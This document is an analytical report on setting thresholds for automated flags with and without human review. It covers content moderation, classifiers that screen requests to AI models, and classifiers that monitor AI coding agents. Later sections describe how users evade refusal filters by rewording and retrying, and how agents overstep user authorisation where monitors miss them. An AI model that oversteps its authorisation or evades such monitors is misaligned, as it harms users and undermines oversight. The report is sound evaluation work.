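The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People with this bias overlook problems that the system fails to flag, which lowers the catch rate under full review. They also act on the system's bad advice, which raises the share of false flags that a reviewer confirms under flag review. According to the report, the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is for the result.

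In *alert fatigue*, by contrast, a reviewer who sees a long run of harmless cases stops expecting anything else and responds out of habit. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits this pattern. Some users stop reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

In the worked example, the flag-review formula gives a lenient threshold at which 97% of the flags are false. A steady supply of false flags makes careful reviewers careless. Unless the designer allows for this fatigue, the system will run at a threshold suited to a fresh reviewer.

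Reviewers can also give an alarm the wrong weight. Meyer and Kuchar modelled trust as how much a person changes their standard of evidence when an alarm sounds, compared with the best amount. Too much trust makes the pair perform like the alarm alone, and too little makes it perform like the person alone. The pair beats its better member only within a narrow range between these extremes. A person who distrusts a much better system and overrules it on weaker evidence replaces a better judgement with a worse one. In the experiments Meyer and Kuchar reviewed, people tended to rely too much on worthless alarms and too little on good ones. In one experiment, participants who listened for a sound with the help of a highly reliable visual cue paid less attention to the sound, although listening still gave them better evidence than the cue did.

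A flag from a lenient system is weaker evidence, so even a reviewer who weighs everything correctly should be harder to convince. By Meyer and Kuchar's formula, if the threshold in the worked example drops from 4.95 to 0.39, the reviewer should require evidence about five times as strong before confirming a flag. The reviewer will then confirm fewer false flags but also fewer correct ones, so an organisation should measure both rates at the threshold it uses, and measure them again if the threshold changes.

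Managers can also shift the standard. A consulting firm advised the Michigan agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". It also proposed requiring examiners to get a manager's approval if they disagreed with the program's recommendation, which would have made confirming a finding easier than dismissing it.

Michigan's staff also used the same decision rules as the program, so an unanswered questionnaire counted as fraud whether a person or the program made the decision. When the agency had re-examined about half of the cases in which staff had some involvement, 72% of the reversals involved a practice of spreading a person's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks. That practice could make it look as if people had worked in weeks when they were unemployed, and the US Department of Labor later disallowed it. A reviewer who applies the same faulty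 rule as the first check will repeat most of its mistakes.

### What a weak reviewer does to the threshold

The table varies the reviewer in the worked example to show how much the assumed rates matter. The 10,000 cases and the costs (20 for a miss, 1 for a wrongful action, 0.02 for a review) stay the same. The second row uses the rates from Yan's flag-review group. The third uses the 13.6% from Anthropic's testers and, as a stand-in for the share of false flags that reviewers confirm, the 3% of prompts that users reject in ordinary use. Those testers were not checking flags, so the third row is only an illustration. The rates in the fourth row are invented.

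| Reviewer | Correct flags confirmed | False flags confirmed | Total cost at a threshold of 0.39 | Best threshold | Total cost at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed earlier | 90% | 5% | 536 | 0.39 | 536 |
| Yan's rates | 54% | 11% | 1,384 | 1.2 | 1,295 |
| Dismisses almost everything | 13.6% | 3% | 1,898 | 1.8 | 1,843 |
| Confirms almost everything | 95% | 80% | 2,673 | 4.3 | 1,189 |
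| None | n/a | n/a | 3,114 | 4.95 | 1,197 |

A threshold of 0.39 is right only for the reviewer it was designed for. If the reviewer confirms almost everything, the system causes about 2,400 wrongful actions even though a person nominally checks each one. Most of the harm that seems to come from removing this reviewer therefore occurs while they are still in place. The best threshold for this reviewer is 4.3, and at that threshold removing them makes almost no difference.

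With the reviewer who dismisses almost everything, the system costs 1,843 even at the best threshold, barely less than the 2,000 that would result from ignoring every case. Removing this reviewer would lower the cost to 1,197, but only if the threshold also rises. If it stays at 0.39, the cost goes up from 1,898 to 3,114, because the reviewer had been dismissing false flags along with the correct ones.

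Full review by the reviewer assumed earlier multiplied the standalone threshold by 9.5. The multiplier is about 2.4 for the 34 people in Yan's first group, who caught 60% of overreach and wrongly blocked 6% of legitimate actions, and about 1.1 for someone who catches 13.6% and wrongly blocks 3%. If the catch rate drops to 5% after a long session, the multiplier is practically 1. Removing a weak reviewer therefore requires little change to the threshold, provided that the organisation set it for that reviewer. If the organisation assumed a good reviewer, the threshold is already much too high, and the system is letting through overreach that nobody else will catch.

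### Whether the reviewer should stay

These results lend weight to the objection that removing reviewers changes little if they catch little, and helps if they overrule a better system. Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist, and three co-authors make this case for medicine in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a perspective published in the journal JAMA in August 2026. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, adding a doctor to correct its errors will probably make the results worse.

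*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by about 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by about 0.54 standard deviations. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

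Two tasks from one of those experiments show the pattern. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

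Emanuel and his co-authors add two reasons to expect this in medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Experts tend to overrule an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate, and doctors may lose skills that they leave to software. They concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases and that some recent studies still found doctors equal or better. Two of the four co-authors have a financial stake in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

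The meta-analysis has limits. It covers experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, their results varied enormously, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the experiments may not resemble real working conditions. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) replies that such research gives too little attention to how people learn to work with an AI. Someone who never finds out which decisions were wrong has little chance to learn when to overrule the system.

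The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all still recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before use, according to the BMJ (2026). John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop".

*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary in *Diagnostic and Interventional Radiology*, gives a fuller argument for keeping clinicians involved. It argues that autonomous systems do well on narrow tasks but badly on context, unusual cases and value judgements, and that a person has to be accountable when a decision affects a life. One of its examples is a diagnostic system that researchers built from the best available AI agent for each step. It was 67.7% accurate, compared with 77.4% for a system whose weaker agents worked together better. No clinicians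 took part in that comparison, so it provides little evidence about whether to keep them involved.

The commentary also cites a 2024 study in which, by its account, high-performing clinicians became almost 50% less accurate with AI support because they deferred to the machine even when their first judgement had been right. The commentary treats this as a reason to design better partnerships, but the finding equally describes the reviewer in the table who confirms almost everything.

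The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. *Beyond autonomy* accepts autonomous use for low-risk, high-volume work such as reporting normal chest X-rays, and Emanuel and his co-authors limit their claim to cognitive tasks where AI is consistently better. They still disagree about how good the reviewer is at each task, and the reviewer's skill determines how far the threshold should move.

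If Emanuel and his co-authors are right about a task, a hospital can remove the doctor and expect better results, but only if it uses the standalone threshold. In the table, the system alone at a threshold of 4.95 costs less than the system at 0.39 with any of the three weaker reviewers. Without a reviewer, the system at 0.39 costs more than with any of them. If *Beyond autonomy* is right, the doctor supplies evidence that the software lacks, so removing the doctor requires a larger change in the threshold, and the hospital will lose accuracy even after making it.

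## Content and misuse classifiers: when a flag becomes a block

In March 2020, YouTube's video reviewers stayed home because of the pandemic, and the company let software do much of their work. Until then, it had relied mainly on people to review flagged videos. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers found in a normal quarter that millions of flagged videos did not break its rules.

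YouTube considered limiting removals to what its remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. It chose instead to let the software remove videos that nobody had checked, knowing that some of them would be harmless. In the second quarter of 2020, it took down more than twice as many videos as in the first. Removals more than tripled in violent extremism and child safety, where it deliberately accepted lower accuracy.

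The post gives no thresholds, but the totals allow a rough estimate of how often reviewers had been confirming flags. If the software flagged as many videos as before and every flag now led to a removal, reviewers had been confirming fewer than half of the flags, and fewer than a third in the two sensitive areas. If their judgements were right, most of the videos removed that spring broke no rule. The estimate is rough because some reviewers kept working, people may have uploaded different videos during the lockdowns, and YouTube may also have moved the threshold.

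The flag-review formula suggests a middle course between YouTube's two options, which is to remove videos automatically but at a higher threshold than the one for review. However, YouTube had reasons to set a low threshold. It considered missed videos especially harmful in the two sensitive areas, and it reduced the harm from wrongful removals by setting a much higher threshold for strikes, the penalties against a whole channel that a removal can normally bring. If no person had checked a video, YouTube issued a strike only when the software had very high confidence in the violation.

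### What appeals leave out

The share of YouTube appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%, which is the usual evidence that accuracy fell. However, owners appealed fewer than 3% of removals. MyJoyOnline, citing the Financial Times, reports that there were about 320,000 appeals from 11 million removals and that YouTube then brought back human moderators.

If half of those appeals succeeded, YouTube found about 160,000 wrongful removals and 160,000 correct ones. Nobody rechecked the other 10.7 million removals, so these figures alone are consistent with any error rate from 1.5% to 98.5%.

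People who know that their video was harmless have more reason to appeal, so 50% probably overstates the error rate among all removals. The number of reinstatements understates the number of errors, because some owners of harmless videos never appeal. Withholding strikes probably made appeals even less common, because owners had less to lose.

Between the two quarters, appeals doubled and removals slightly more than doubled, so owners contested about the same share of removals as before, but they won twice as often. Unless a different kind of owner was appealing, the software was making more mistakes.

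Such figures change when appeals stop, as happened on Instagram. EFF, a digital-rights group, examined Facebook's transparency report for the same months, which recorded no appeals on Instagram in the second quarter.

| Instagram, 2020 | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Removed as terrorist content | 440,000 | 380,000 |
| Restored | 690 | 70 |
| Removed as child nudity or exploitation | about 1,000,000 | about 500,000 |
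| Restored | 16,200 | 10 |

The error rate for child nudity and exploitation, measured by restorations, fell from 1.6% to 0.002% in the quarter when the company relied more heavily on software. It is more likely that wrongly removed images stayed down because nobody could contest them than that the software became about 800 times as accurate.

But a company can also find mistakes without appeals. Facebook also had very few appeals that quarter, yet it restored, without any user asking, 533,000 of the 8.7 million posts removed as terrorist content. That is 6%, about twice the share it had restored a quarter earlier.

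### Fewer removals, then fewer reviewers

YouTube now has a rule closer to the one the formulas suggest. According to its current guidance, software decides alone only when it has high confidence that a video breaks the rules. Other suspicious videos go to a trained reviewer, so the scores below the threshold for automatic removal form a review band. A person handles every appeal. YouTube also trains its software on the reviewers' decisions, so a company that cuts review loses some of the data it needs to keep its classifier accurate.

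Meta also moved towards fewer removals in January 2025, when it announced that it would rely less on automated scanning and concentrate on severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. It removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of that year, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a drop of more than 75% in US enforcement mistakes.

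A higher threshold would produce the same pattern of fewer removals, both wrongful and correct. But Meta had also decided to allow more speech, so removals may have fallen partly because some posts no longer broke a rule.

The company has since started to publish the precision of its removals, which is a better measure than appeals because it also covers removals that nobody appealed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

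Even at that precision, the number of mistakes can be very large. Meta puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people post, which allows for up to 100 million mistakes in every hundred billion posts. The average also doesn't show temporary increases in errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

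To account for violations its systems miss, which precision does not measure, Meta uses labelled samples to estimate how common violating content still is. It has begun to use AI in that measurement too. If the AI that measures violations overlooks the same posts as the AI that removes them, the published figures will omit those posts.

Meta announced a larger change in March 2026, when it planned to use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside moderation companies, RTÉ reported. It would deploy the new systems only after they had consistently outperformed its current methods, according to Social Media Today. By June, language models had replaced people on about half of review requests, and Meta was aiming for at least 90% automation in some categories by the end of the year, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings.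 It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026).

Meta justifies the change by saying that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. If that is right, a better detector has replaced the reviewers, and the results need not get worse. YouTube, by contrast, removed a check in 2020 without replacing it. When a language model checks another system's flags, the flag-review formula still applies, with the model's error rates in place of the person's and a much lower cost per review, so the first system's threshold can stay low.

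However, models trained on the same past decisions may share more false positives with each other than with a person. The 13% is also an average, not a figure for borderline cases. Some Meta employees have warned that the change is happening too fast and with too little oversight.

### When the flag removes an account

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion for alleged fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Constantin (2026) retells her case from the New York Times in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* and reports that Meta was also giving AI more responsibility for appeals, so even an appeal may not be reviewed by a person.

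Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. That is a reasonable defence of the newer models, but it does not explain why Hanson's appeal failed. Five cases that reporters selected also do not show how common wrongful bans are.

The same caution applies to comments submitted to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Its first case about a disabled account, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), drew more than 750. Many commenters had lost accounts for allegedly sharing child exploitation material and insisted that they had never posted anything like it. Many believed that no person had looked at their case, even on appeal.

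Some commenters had lost accounts after strangers broke into them. Hackers also seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, another person in Constantin's article, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. In such cases the software can classify a post correctly and the ban can still be wrong, because the owner didn't post it. A company needs evidence about the person as well as the post before it disables an account, so a threshold that suits removing posts is too low for bans even if the classifier is perfect.

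Meta partly allows for this with strikes. A first strike usually brings only a warning, and strikes expire after a year. An account is disabled when it reaches a set number of strikes, with a separate limit for severe ones. But for the most serious violations, a single post can be enough to get an account disabled. The Board objected that in those cases Meta has nothing between a permanent ban and the ordinary strike system, and suggested a long but temporary suspension where there are mitigating factors.

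Requiring more evidence before every ban would also harm people. In the Board's case, an Instagram user had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review them until the journalist complained to Meta employees she knew. The Board agreed with the permanent ban that followed but criticised the delay.

The harm from a wrongful ban also depends on when it happens. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. On most days, such a short suspension would have mattered little. Meta later said its automated protections had reacted wrongly to an AI tool that was reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts. During Brazil's election that month, Meta told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns'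 advertising accounts within two hours. This review takes place after the restriction and is reserved for accounts where a mistake would be unusually harmful.

### Requests to AI models

Companies that run AI models use similar classifiers to screen requests. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a developer's safeguards, and how it tests them, determine whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Requests for help with such attacks are much rarer than bad posts on a social network, so the base rate matters even more.

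Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and 1 in 100,000, or 1,000, is harmful. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each day it correctly flags 950 harmful requests and wrongly flags about 100,000 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 0.94%, although its sensitivity and false positive rate both look excellent.

This result is useful for a review queue. About one flagged request in 106 is harmful, compared with one in 100,000 of all requests. A false flag takes perhaps a minute of the reviewer's time. The queue is still expensive, since at that rate it would occupy about 210 people working eight-hour days. Alert fatigue would also be likely, because 99% of the flags are false.

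Someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day has a 45% chance of at least one false flag within a month. If each flag led to an account ban, the service would lose nearly half of such customers every month in order to ban a few hundred people a day who had asked for something dangerous.

Refusing the request is a milder action and can be justified even when precision is below 1%. If helping with a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the 950 correct refusals far outweigh the 100,000 wrongful ones. If it is only 100 times as bad, and one wrongful refusal counts as one unit of harm, refusing every flagged request results in 105,000 units of harm a day. Answering every request would result in 100,000, so the service would be slightly better off with no filter.

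A higher threshold solves this. Assume, as in the earlier example, that the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two identical bell curves. Error rates this low require the curves to be about 4.7 standard deviations apart. The threshold in the example is then a likelihood ratio of about 31, while under the standalone rule it is about 1,000. At 1,000, the classifier refuses 818 harmful requests and about 6,500 harmless ones, and the daily loss falls from 105,000 to about 24,700.

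The threshold of 31 would be the best one under the flag-review formula if flagged requests waited for a reviewer who confirms 90% of correct flags and 1% of false ones, and if each review cost a little under 0.02 units.

### A threshold for each action

A service can use several thresholds on the same score, each for a different action. It might log a slightly suspicious request for later study, add a warning to its answer to a more suspicious one, refuse the next and suspend the account behind the worst. Moving up to a more severe action is worthwhile when

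p/(1 − p) > (extra loss if the request is harmless)/(extra loss prevented if it is harmful)

where p is the probability that the request is harmful. This is the standalone rule applied to each step. The table uses the same classifier and invented losses. A warning prevents half of the harm by putting some people off. A suspension prevents more than a refusal does because it also stops the person's later requests.

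| Action | Loss if harmless | Loss prevented if harmful | Probability needed | Harmful requests above threshold, of 1,000 | Harmless requests above threshold, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.01 | 20 | 0.05% | 938 | 70,000 |
| Warn | 0.1 | 50 | 0.3% | 878 | 18,000 |
| Refuse | 1 | 100 | 1.8% | 784 | 3,900 |
| Suspend | 1,000 | 150 | 95% | 243 | 3 |

A suspension requires a probability more than 50 times as high as a refusal does, because it does 1,000 times as much harm to an innocent person and prevents only 50% more harm. The refusal threshold is 1.8% rather than the standalone rule's 1%, because a warning would already have prevented half of the harm. If the company can quickly restore a wrongly suspended account, the suspension does less harm and its threshold can be lower.

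A single request rarely justifies a suspension, so a company may prefer to count flags, as Meta does with strikes. Counting works badly if the flags come from a threshold that produces many false positives. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a person who sends 20 harmless requests a day collects about seven false flags a year. If the service suspended anyone who reached five flags in a year, it would suspend about 85% of such people. If it counted only flags from a threshold with a false positive rate of 0.001%, it would suspend almost none of them.

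That calculation assumes that false flags are independent. But a toxicologist or a security researcher may, every working day, ask legitimate questions that resemble harmful ones, and the classifier will repeat its mistake. For these users, five flags may be hardly more informative than one, and a person who looked at their history could see why.

### People who try again

The 95% sensitivity in the example is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches when each is sent once. A person who is refused can reword the request and try again, and the harm depends on whether any attempt succeeds. If each version has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success is 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45.

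Real attempts are not independent. A classifier may recognise some requests however they are worded, and many people give up after one refusal. Others learn from each refusal what to change, and succeed sooner than the calculation suggests. Tests therefore tend to overstate how well a classifier works, especially if the test requests came from people who were not trying to get past a filter. The 89% that Anthropic reported for its classifier of agent commands also comes from single attempts.

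Removing the reviewer makes this problem worse. When a flag sends a request to a person, the sender may not learn that it was flagged. An automatic refusal immediately shows the sender that the request crossed the threshold. A reviewer who saw the same request in a dozen wordings would also become suspicious, but a filter that scores each request separately does not detect the repetition.

Lowering the threshold makes the classifier harder to get past, but it also produces many more false flags. At a sensitivity of 99%, a person would need 69 attempts for an even chance of success, instead of 14. The classifier in the example reaches that sensitivity only at a false positive rate of 0.8%, or about 800,000 false flags a day.

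The attempts themselves provide better evidence. A person who makes 14 attempts against a filter with 95% sensitivity triggers about 13 flags, often within minutes and on the same subject. These are much stronger evidence than 13 flags scattered over two years of ordinary use. A service that scores whole conversations or accounts can detect this pattern, although someone who spreads the attempts over many accounts can partly avoid detection.

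### When no threshold is good enough

In November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of its most capable new models, known as frontier models, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that Anthropic had found the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It is unclear from the passage whether the classifiers were missing too many harmful requests or blocking too many harmless ones.

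The two problems are connected, and a more capable model makes both worse. Suppose a new model's help with a harmful request would do 100 times as much damage as the old model's, while wrongful refusals do the same harm as before. Using the table's figures, the best threshold for refusing falls from 1.8% to about 0.02%. The same classifier then misses 39 harmful requests a day instead of 216, but it wrongly refuses about 145,000 harmless ones instead of 3,900. The total harm from misses still rises about eighteenfold, because each miss does 100 times as much damage.

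If the company kept the old threshold to spare its customers, it would still miss 216 requests a day, and each would do the greater damage. To miss only 39 a day while wrongly refusing no more than 3,900, it would need a classifier that separates the two kinds of request by about 5.7 standard deviations instead of 4.7.

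## Monitors of AI agents: from approval prompts to automatic blocking

A misuse classifier checks what people ask for. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to carry out one request, and any of them could delete a database or publish a password, so the actions need checking too. Anthropic's Claude Code originally left this to the user, who had to approve every file change and command. As Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out, this meant users couldn't start a large task and leave it running unattended.

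In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Users were accepting 93% of prompts at the time, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and some had turned the prompts off. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, had built a tool for flag review, in which a small model approved about 90% of actions and passed the sensitive ones to a person over Slack. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that he shelved the tool when auto mode came out. Auto mode has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

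### How auto mode decides

Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once. Edits to files inside the user's project also go ahead at once, because the user can inspect and reverse them later through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the classifier, a language model instructed to look for harmful actions that the user has not authorised.

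The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". The action runs unless this stage flags it, in which case a second stage reviews the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

Neither stage receives the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not argue the classifier into a bad decision, and it left out the outputs because attackers can plant instructions in them. In its tests, including both also made the classifier worse at recognising actions that went too far.

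Some settings that suited manual approval would have been dangerous in auto mode. To avoid constant prompts, many users had written rules that let whole classes of commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had such rules for shell commands, and that many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode sets aside the broadest rules because the riskiest commands would otherwise never reach the classifier.

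### A second stage in the reviewer's place

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
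| Misses, synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The first stage works like a system with a lenient threshold, and the second does the reviewer's job. Based on the table, the second stage confirms 4.7% of the first stage's false flags (0.4 out of 8.5) and 89% of its correct flags on overeager actions (83 out of 93.4). The reviewer in the earlier worked example had almost the same rates, 5% and 90%, but the human testers in Anthropic's later study stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

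Like a human reviewer, the second stage can only remove flags, so it adds to the first stage's misses. Of every 100 overeager actions, the first stage flags about 93, and the second lets about 10 of those through.

Anthropic could have used the first stage alone and raised its threshold until false positives fell to 0.4%. If the scores follow two identical bell curves, as in the earlier examples, the first stage's error rates imply that the curves are 2.9 standard deviations apart. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, the first stage alone would miss about 41% of overeager actions, compared with 17% for the two stages together. Reasoning distinguishes overeager actions from acceptable ones more accurately using the same evidence, and the fast first stage avoids the need to reason about every action.

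In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

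The 17% is a rough estimate because it represents only about nine of the 52 actions, and chance alone could have moved it by several points. Anthropic drew the 52 from cases that an employee had refused or that a later check had flagged, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may do worse on those.

### What happens after a block

If every block ended the session, even a low false positive rate would make long tasks impractical. Claude Code instead returns the refusal to the agent with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. A wrongful block usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user what to do, or ends the run if there is no user to ask.

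This redesign reduces F, the loss from a wrongful action, and so lowers the best threshold. But F still rises as blocks accumulate, because the twentieth block interrupts or ends the work. The first stage alone would wrongly block about 42 actions in a run of 500 and would typically reach the 20-block limit after about 235 actions, so few long runs would finish unattended.

In shorter runs, where the limit rarely matters, the second stage is harder to justify. It removes 8.1 percentage points of false positives but adds 10.4 points of misses. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, the second stage is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a wrongful block. Losing a production database is surely worse than 780 retries. Consistent with this, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, and recommends that users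 review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he does so.

### How errors add up over a long run

At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a run of 500 harmless actions has about an 87% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.996^500), and such runs average two wrongful blocks. This calculation counts only actions that reach the classifier and assumes that its errors are independent.

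Wrongful blocks are probably not independent of one another. After a block, the agent often tries something similar, and the classifier may block that too, for the same reason. The default settings also mark only the user's working repository as trusted. A company that keeps its code and data on other servers may get the same wrongful block many times a day until someone adds those servers to the settings, while other users get none.

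If the overall rate stays at 0.4% but each wrongful block has an even chance of being followed immediately by another, wrongful blocks come in clusters of two on average. The chance of at least one wrongful block in 500 actions falls from 87% to about 63%, but the chance of three in a row, which stops the run, rises from about 1 in 30,000 to 22%. The average false positive rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an unattended run will end early.

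Vorwerck reports that Gusto found a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. If every denial were wrongful and the errors were independent, 10% would correspond to about 26 checked actions per session at Anthropic's error rate. Longer sessions would suggest that wrongful blocks either cluster or are rarer at Gusto than at Anthropic. Vorwerck does not give session lengths, and some of the denials were presumably correct.

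Misses also accumulate over a run. If one action in 1,000 is overeager and the classifier misses 17% of those, a run of 500 actions has about an 8% chance of carrying out at least one overeager action undetected. An organisation with 100 such runs a day would have about eight affected runs.

This assumes that the agent's mistakes and the classifier's are unrelated, although both are Claude models. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for such pairs. Let b be the probability that the agent makes a mistake in a given situation and t the probability that the checker misses it. Averaged over all situations, the share of mistakes that get through is

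average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the agent makes the most mistakes in the situations where the checker is weakest. Shared training data makes this likely, since an agent that reads too much into a user's request may have a checker that does the same. Ghanem suggests dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. The miss rates in Anthropic's table, 17% for overeager actions and 5.7% for data leaks, give a ratio of about 3, but the two dangers are so different that this is weak evidence of dependence.

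### Why one test found 7% misses and another 81%

Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The extra information seems to have changed how the classifier ranks actions, although some of the difference may be random. On attacks that Apollo had held back, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. A lower threshold would also have reduced misses, but it could not have caused new ones, because it only adds flags. Anthropic does not say what happened to false positives.

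An independent test a few months earlier had a far worse result. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions on AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 tasks.

The tasks are deliberately ambiguous. The agent is asked to delete old code branches or stored files, cancel computing jobs, or restart services, in wording that ranges from an exact command to "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each permitted target is next to similar ones that belong to someone else or are outside the request. Anthropic had instead collected cases in which an agent overstepped during ordinary work. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%.

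The counting differs as well. Ji and colleagues counted all 253 attempts to change something, including repeated attempts after a block. They judged 142 of these unauthorised, and auto mode allowed 115. Of those 115, 51 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode never sends to the classifier, so each counted as a miss. The classifier missed 64 (70%) of the 91 unauthorised actions it did check. One kind of task, deleting stored files, produced 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the miss rate across all unauthorised actions is 64%.

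The result is still poor after these adjustments. Anthropic had listed vague requests to clean up branches or cancel a job as examples of what auto mode should block, and AmPermBench includes both. Auto mode missed 17 of 22 unauthorised actions in the branch tasks and 17 of 32 in the job tasks.

Auto mode blocked 19% of the unauthorised actions and 20% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks the classifier did no better than chance. Moving the threshold would only have increased or reduced correct and mistaken blocks together.

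In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions, counting only actions that went to a checker. Claude Code missed 54% of the unauthorised ones, compared with 80% for Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% for OpenAI's Codex. The reason they found was that 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions across the three products broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, for example, the user asked for old files to be deleted without saying whose, but the benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own.

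When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to each request and resubmitted the same actions, misses and wrongful blocks both fell sharply. The table shows the results for Claude Code alongside the earlier ones.

| Test of Claude Code's auto mode | Unauthorised or harmful actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions, March 2026 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Apollo's attacks, after the changes | 7% | not given |
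| AmPermBench, all actions | 81% | 20% |
| AmPermBench, actions the classifier checked | 70% | 32% |
| November re-test, original requests | 54% | 37% |
| November re-test, rules stated | 8% | 2% |

The last two rows are based on only 24 unauthorised actions, and the checker's decisions vary between passes. With the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three passes. The improvement is still far larger than that variation, and the other two products improved similarly.

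A more capable checker did not have the same effect. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with a stronger model from the same company. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The human reviewer had therefore been supplying knowledge that no threshold can replace. A user who reads a prompt knows which files are theirs, even if the request didn't say so. Unless an organisation writes this knowledge down as rules before it removes the prompts, the classifier has to guess it. When Yang and colleagues reran the 128 tasks on all three products with such rules in place, the agents also stopped attempting any unauthorised actions. Those rules came from the benchmark's answer key, though, and a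 busy developer's rules will be less complete.

### Execute, ask or refuse

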